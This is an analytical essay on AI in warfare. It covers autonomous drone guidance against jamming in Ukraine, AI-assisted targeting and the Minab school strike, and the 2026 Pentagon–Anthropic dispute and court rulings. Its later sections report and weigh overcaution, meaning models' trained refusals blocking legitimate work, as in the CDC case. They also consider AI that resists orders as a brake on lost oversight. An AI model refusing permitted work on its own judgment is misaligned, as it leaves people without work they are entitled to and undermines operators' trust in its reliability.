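Russia and Ukraine have relied more and more on small, cheap drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. According to Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026), Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claims that Ukrainian drone units have hit more than 800,000 targets since the start of 2026 and that drones make over 90% of all strikes on Russian forces. Fedorov is describing his own side's success, but The Kyiv Independent attributes around 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones.

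### How jamming cuts off the pilot

An *FPV* (first-person-view) drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Many carry explosives and blow up when they hit the target. *Jamming* means broadcasting strong radio noise on a drone's frequencies to drown out the pilot's commands. Russian troops surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that each cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Pilots therefore often lose control just before impact. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, long enough to miss a moving truck.

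Kateryna Bondar describes the remedy, *last-mile guidance*, in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), a study from a Washington think tank:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the front and finds a target on the screen, such as a truck.
2. While the drone is still outside the jammer's range, the pilot flips a switch and the software draws a box around the truck.
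3. One algorithm follows the truck from one video frame to the next, and another flies the drone towards it.
4. When jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on, because it no longer needs commands.

A module that does this costs around $50 to $100. Bondar's interviewees put the success rate at around 10 to 20% without it and 70 to 80% with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of nearly seven drones per hit without the module and 1.3 with it.

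These figures are estimates from interviews, some with companies that make such systems. Highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so they gain less from it. The technology was also still rare in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones.

More recent figures mostly cover *interceptors*, drones that chase other drones. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (UNITED24 Media, August 2026) gives success rates of up to 95% with AI assistance. UNITED24 Media, which has Ukrainian government backing, reports elsewhere that President Volodymyr Zelensky has put the average for interceptors at 68%. We can't attribute the difference to AI, because 95% is a best case and 68% is an average.

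Some people close to the fighting are less impressed with AI targeting. A soldier whose unit had tested it told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said that Russia had found a simpler and far more effective answer to jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. The cable unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam.

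Jamming put the Ukrainian and Russian armies under severe pressure to change how they flew drones. One of the two main solutions was to guide drones by cable, which lets a human pilot stay in control until impact. In April 2026, StrategyPage's *Winning* put the share of drones guided this way at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia. Cable-guided drones reportedly miss as much as 80% of the time, according to Army Technology.

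### What the person still decides

Software can take over several different jobs in these drones, and each job it takes over removes human judgement at a different point. People often call all of these drones "autonomous" regardless of which jobs the software does.

| Job the software does | What a person still decides | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The target and usually the route | Steering |
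| Tracking | Which target to hit | Calling off the attack once the link is gone |
| Choosing targets | Where to send the drone and what it may attack | Whether to hit this particular vehicle or person |

Navigation software replaces little human judgement about whom to attack. Ukraine's long-range drones can find their way by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. But analysts study the target beforehand, and one operator described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages.

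With tracking software, the pilot picks the target but may be unable to redirect the drone if a bus then pulls up beside it. The time between lock-on and impact grows as the technology improves. Bondar reports that target recognition once worked from 300 metres, and now works from about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone covers those distances in 11, 36 and 72 seconds. However, a drone without the software usually misses when jamming cuts the link, so the alternative to using it is often a failed attack rather than a carefully supervised one.

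The US Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon* as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone whose software chooses its targets meets this definition. CSIS found no such weapons in regular use in Ukraine in early 2025. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that around 2024, ten drones with no link to any operator flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut, programmed to attack whatever they detected. People later inspected the site with other drones and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

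UNITED24 Media calls this account the only evidence that such a weapon has killed soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target near the end of an attack. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the weapon was used either before the ban or in violation of it. Still, Ukraine has a rule that keeps people in the decision even as it fights for survival against a larger army, which is evidence that competition doesn't immediately remove them.

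The rule may protect less judgement than it seems to. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, an October 2026 report by Мартищенко for the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, quotes a speaker who praises AI for spotting a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see at all. An operator who confirms a target they can't make out is relying on the software to have identified it correctly.

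Pressure to give drones more autonomy is growing. McAuliffe (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years, and worries that armies will stop leaving decisions about proportionate force and civilian safety to humans. Kakissis (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026) reports that Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

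Obedience explains little of this so far. Bondar's list of the problems that guidance software solves includes jamming, blocked signals, video delays of two or three seconds, moving targets, and pilots who are tired, stressed or badly trained, but not pilots who refuse to attack.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

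If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in a day, without sleeping, he or she would have about 86 seconds for each. But 100 officers each working a 12-hour shift could spend 72 minutes on each target. And if 50 analysts had spent 30 eight-hour days preparing the list before the war, they would already have spent an average of 12 hours on each target.

We therefore can't tell from the rate of strikes how carefully anyone reviewed them. We would need to know who checked each target, what they looked at, and when.

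How recently a target was checked may matter more than how long the check took. If 1% of the sites on a target list changed from military to civilian use each year (an invented figure), a list of 1,000 left unchecked for five years would have about 49 wrong entries, however many hours analysts originally spent on it. Preparing targets in advance gives people more time to review them, but the information can go out of date in the meantime.

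### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, a US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek reports that it killed about 120 children. Other counts are higher, and Klare counts more than 170 dead, most of them students.

The school building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next to it, which US forces were attacking. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on a preliminary military investigation. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error.

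In July, CNN reported that the military had missed a chance to catch the mistake. Three sources said senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had alerts built into it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to the sources, ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

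Press reports also blame over-reliance on AI, but the public evidence for this is weaker. The New York Times describes officers who used bad data, a mistake they could have made without AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, and its software could have worked as designed and still passed on an old error faster than people could catch it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, under contract terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

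The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing the investigation's findings. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Yet more than 120 days later, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. It still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

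### Would less obedient software have stopped it?

Targeting software pauses or flags a doubtful target only if its makers build it to. A human analyst who noticed a playground in a recent photograph might speak up even if nobody had told them to look for one. Replacing analysts with software could therefore remove objections that nobody had planned for.

But if CNN's sources are right, the platform at Minab did flag uncertainty, and people overruled it. A warning that users can dismiss does little when they are in a hurry, and these alerts did no more good than the warning emails at Knight Capital.

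A stricter platform could have blocked every target until someone had rechecked old intelligence. This would be a mild form of the disobedience Mirsky recommends for AI teammates. If each recheck took two hours, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours, or 167 people on a 12-hour shift. Commanders would probably demand a way to override the block, and the block's value would then depend on how often they used the override.

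The delay would matter less when the target is a building than when it is a missile launcher, which can drive away while an analyst looks for a newer photograph. An attacker may still want to hit everything at once, before the enemy can react. But the side that starts a war, unlike a drone pilot facing a jammer, has some choice about timing.

Human staff don't seem to have resisted much at Minab either. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people had approved the strike. If so, there was a human check, but it failed. The case is a poor example of obedient AI removing a strong human check, because the check was already weak.

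AI may have weakened the check by finding targets faster than military reviewers could assess them. AI-written code overloaded reviewers in a similar way at the company that doubled its output, but nothing published about Minab shows whether this happened there.

Obedient AI may also speed up the building of autonomous weapons. In *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, Poda (2026) cites an Anthropic report that Russian operators are handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Poda also writes that AI has helped Russian drones pick their own targets. A human engineer might refuse such work, and a model that refused could slow it down. The length of the delay would depend on how many willing engineers Russia already has.

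### Why an army might want to keep people

Commanders have selfish reasons to keep human judgement, beginning with the risk of *friendly fire*, or hitting their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. One Ukrainian targeting system can recognise infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, among other things, but recognising a tank doesn't establish whose it is, especially when both armies use Soviet designs. Both sides in Ukraine also put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. These can fool people too, but a decoy that fools one drone may fool every drone running the same software.

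A mistaken attack can also start or widen a war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm and reported it as one. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Petrov couldn't have launched a counter-attack alone, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But he kept the false alarm from going further up the chain of command, where software that simply passed on warnings would have sent it.

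The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A commander who uses AI to prepare a target still has these duties.

These reasons apply only if the people involved have the time and information to disagree. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that relying on a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. The paid testers who approved dangerous coding commands are some evidence for this. Petrov did overrule a machine, but he had minutes to think, and a pilot with eleven seconds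 before impact has much less chance to do so.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander could exercise judgment by sending a drone into an area that holds only enemy vehicles, then letting it choose which ones to hit. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them, but it doesn't ban them.

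The Pentagon's drive to put AI into weapons has revived an argument about the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them. If a drone counts as autonomous only when it selects its own target, one that proposes a target for a hurried operator to confirm may escape the extra review.

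The Pentagon is trying to adopt drones faster. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations, and directs officials to nominate a commander by 7 January. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

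The new command is meant to remove obstacles created by separate budgets, slow purchasing and rivalry between services, none of which are caused by obedient AI. Its official mission is to build and adapt unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, which it could do with drones that people steer. But more of these drones would need more pilots, which gives the Pentagon a reason to let each person supervise several at once and approve less of what each drone does.

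International talks have produced less. A group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva to decide what to do next. There, the International Committee of the Red Cross called on them to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

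The convention works by consensus, so a few states that want autonomous weapons can block a ban. Those states could negotiate one elsewhere only if they trusted each other to keep it, and compliance would be unusually hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person to confirm its target can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could remove the confirmation step by changing the software. Inspectors might not learn of a violation even after an attack. Everything publicly known about the attack near Bakhmut, for example, comes from an engineer who chose to talk about it.

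## The Pentagon's demand for AI that accepts any lawful use

In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, an AI supplier that would not allow every lawful use of its models. If obedient AI speeds the loss of human oversight, less obedient AI might slow that loss, unless buyers switch to AI that complies. The dispute is the closest thing to a real test of this, although the company did most of the refusing and its AI did very little.

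### A memo against delay

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Hegseth issued on 9 January. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't explain whether "alignment" means that AI pursues the goals its makers intended or that officials agree on a plan, but either way he accepts more mistakes in return for speed.

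Much of the memo is about removing obstacles to adopting AI. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing, certification and contracting among the areas where he wants to eliminate "blockers". Officials who deny a data request from the department's AI office must justify the denial within seven days. New models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress" and said that barriers such as testing were "now treated as operational risks".

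Some of these barriers probably deserve to go, since soldiers gain nothing from a form that nobody reads or a model that is two years out of date. But the memo orders monthly reports on speed, and to someone measuring speed, a test that would have caught a dangerous fault looks like delay, just as a useless form does. An official who wants to keep a test may now have to defend it before a board whose purpose is to remove barriers. Hegseth didn't need obedient AI for any of this, because he already had authority over the people causing the delay.

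He had less authority over suppliers. The memo calls for models free from usage policies that limit lawful military applications. It requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

This language moves the decision about which lawful uses to allow from the supplier to the Pentagon. It doesn't remove a human approver from any strike, and Directive 3000.09 still requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the directive is Pentagon policy, which the department can change without asking Congress. A supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would then have no contractual right to object.

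### What each side wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin gives the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and other uses forbidden to ordinary customers. The terms had always excluded two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

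In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He told the Pentagon that he based these limits on how the company's models fail and wasn't second-guessing military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

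The Pentagon mainly argued that the government should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a software company for setting the wrong limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". According to Fox News, the Pentagon also denied wanting to use Claude for either excluded purpose.

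Even then, the exclusions could restrict the Pentagon, because it and its supplier may interpret a contract term differently. For example, if a commander let drones choose which enemy vehicles to hit, Anthropic could call it lethal autonomous warfare while the Pentagon called it an ordinary attack under human command.

The Pentagon had practical reasons to worry about such disagreements. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An officer under fire can't wait for a supplier's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court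 record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a legal label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because one treats the company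 as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men gave the Pentagon about six months to switch. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and the software that helped choose targets reportedly used Claude.

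Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about 1 September.

In court, the government's lawyers described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for other customers. The designation also wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, so the Pentagon could end up running code that Claude had written.

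### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the exclusion under the other law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, printed part of its reasoning, which was that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" in the middle of a war. Anthropic then won its case before Lin and lost in Washington:

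| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
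| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The exclusion stands |

Lin found that the Pentagon's fears had little support. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped this claim and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Anthropic's two exclusions had been in its contracts for two years, and during that time the company had received security clearance and consistent praise.

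Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism, and that doing so violated the company's right to free speech. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI supplier, but that everything beyond that was unlawful, including the order to every federal agency and the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government.

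In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges gave this uncertainty more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but read the 2018 law as covering anyone who manipulates a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. They answered the point about access by noting that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

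Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports her view that "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive subversion because the law lists it beside "sabotage". She didn't think the law covered a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

The two courts applied different definitions of supply chain risk, so they could both be right about that, but their accounts of why the Pentagon acted conflict. Hegseth's ultimatum demanded a contract term, which supports the appeals court's account. His announcement three days later attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, which supports Lin's. He may well have had both motives. Lin thought the Pentagon would probably have made a deal quietly after punishing the company in public.

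The motive matters to other suppliers. If Lin is right, a company could keep its limits and risk only the contract, provided that the courts protect its right to criticise. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon can bar a supplier's products from its own systems and its contractors' military work because the supplier refused the term. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

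The ruling may not last. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

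### A supplier that refuses and software that refuses

Anthropic's two exclusions were contract terms. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The version for national security users includes software that scores requests for risk, but the software can't block them and Anthropic can't see the scores.

A limit can also come from a model's training, as when Claude declines to help make a biological weapon. The two kinds of limit work very differently:

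| | Contract term | Refusal trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| If a user ignores the limit | The software may still do the task | The software declines the task |
| Must the supplier find out? | Yes, before it can complain or sue | No |
| How the buyer can escape it | Negotiate or change supplier | Get a version without it or change supplier |
| Main risk for the buyer | A dispute over what the term means | A refusal of legitimate work, perhaps at a bad moment |

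The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ran into the second kind of limit in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model trained to be careful with the general public may refuse such questions anyway. Anthropic worked with the government to let the agency use the model, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

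The CDC's trouble supports the Pentagon's worry about reliability. A trained refusal depends on how the model interprets a situation, and the buyer can't read the model's rules in advance as it can read a contract. Testing would find many of these refusals but not all. Katsas said at a hearing in May that there was still a concern that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this concern applies to every supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

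The dispute is therefore more informative about disobedient suppliers than about disobedient AI. Anthropic's limits would have prevented a buyer that kept to its contract from fully delegating lethal decisions to Claude. A buyer willing to break the contract would have faced only whatever resistance Anthropic had trained into the model. But the appeals court's reading of the law could affect trained refusals more than contract terms, because the judges relied on restrictions inside Claude as evidence of risk. Under that reading, a developer might create a supply chain risk by training its model to be one of the "many hands" that refuse an illegitimate order.

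### Who took the work

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide it with AI. The two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Amodei runs Anthropic, which had just lost the work to a competitor, so his description isn't neutral.

A software safety layer could preserve some limits even under a contract that permits any lawful use. But if it blocked a task the Pentagon wanted, OpenAI could face the same complaint as Anthropic. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk a designation of its own. Hegseth's memo also covers every AI contract, so a new supplier should expect to sign the same language Anthropic refused.

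The designation also worried customers outside the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts hadn't yet ended, but Lin attributed this to the court order that had blocked the measures.

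Other developers can see from this that refusing the Pentagon is expensive, whatever the courts decide. This resembles selection by exit, with a powerful customer removing a supplier that refuses its terms. But Anthropic survived and attracted support. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief on its side, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges. If this support helps Anthropic recruit, as Amodei's "race to the top" assumes, it will offset some of what the company lost by refusing.

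### How much delay did the refusal cause?

The email negotiations lasted from early December to early March, and the order to remove Claude allowed another six months. A single supplier's refusal therefore seems to have occupied the Pentagon for about nine months, whereas under the six-step argument an obedient AI would have accepted the change in an afternoon. The court cases have gone on longer than the nine months.

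But the two excluded uses weren't delayed for most of those nine months. The Pentagon needed six months to remove Claude from existing work, such as analysing intelligence. To start an excluded use, it needed only one other suitable model on the right network. If OpenAI's model could do the job, the delay lasted only as long as it took to install and test that model. Nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon was waiting to begin either use, so there may have been no delay at all.

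Anthropic's refusal also led to a dispute that turned its two exclusions from private contract terms into a public question about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which judges, officers and voters could debate. Public attention makes it more likely that people will use any delay to write better rules.

The next refusal may delay the Pentagon less. Anthropic's clearance to support classified work took 18 months of vetting, and a supplier without clearance would face a similar wait. Hegseth's memo aims to shorten such waits by speeding up security approvals. It also orders *modular* systems, in which the Pentagon can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Modular systems are good engineering, and they protect the Pentagon from supplier price increases. If a model refused, they would also let the Pentagon replace it in weeks instead of months.

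A developer well ahead of its rivals, however, can insist on more limits for as long as it stays ahead. Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth's formal designation, which suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Claude. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using it around the same time. Lin wondered why the government would seek such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. The simplest answer is that agencies make exceptions for a product they badly need.

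### What would make a limit hold

Suppliers that want to keep a limit face the same problem as the freight brokers. Suppose the Pentagon will spend $200 million on AI, the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and two equally good suppliers could share it. If only one drops the limit, it gets the full $200 million and the other gets nothing. If both drop it, each gets $100 million, the same as if both had kept it and the Pentagon had still bought from them. A limit that applied to every supplier would therefore cost them nothing, as long as the Pentagon kept buying.

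A voluntary pact between the suppliers would be as hard to keep as one between the brokers, and an agreement between competitors over what to sell might violate antitrust law. The Pentagon could also refuse to buy from either supplier, or run a model that anyone can download and modify. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic would apply even more strongly to a pact, because several unelected companies would be deciding together what the military may do.

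A statute avoids most of these problems. Congress could prohibit particular uses, or require a person to approve particular decisions, and the rule would apply to every supplier and to software the Pentagon writes itself. It would also fit the system Hegseth has created, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements and "any lawful use" excludes whatever Congress makes unlawful. Every contract with that language would automatically include the new limit, and no supplier would have to refuse anything.

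This would also answer the Pentagon's main argument, since elected representatives would set the limit. The Pentagon might still object that a statute is slow to change and that foreign rivals wouldn't have to obey it. Congress may also decline to act, or may choose weaker limits than Anthropic did, so a democratic process doesn't guarantee more human oversight.

Someone would also have to check that the Pentagon obeyed the statute. Anthropic couldn't see what officers asked Claude to do, so even if the Pentagon had accepted the company's two exclusions, Anthropic might never have learned of a violation. Congress could require the military to keep records of how it uses AI in lethal operations and surveillance, and to let inspectors with security clearances read them.
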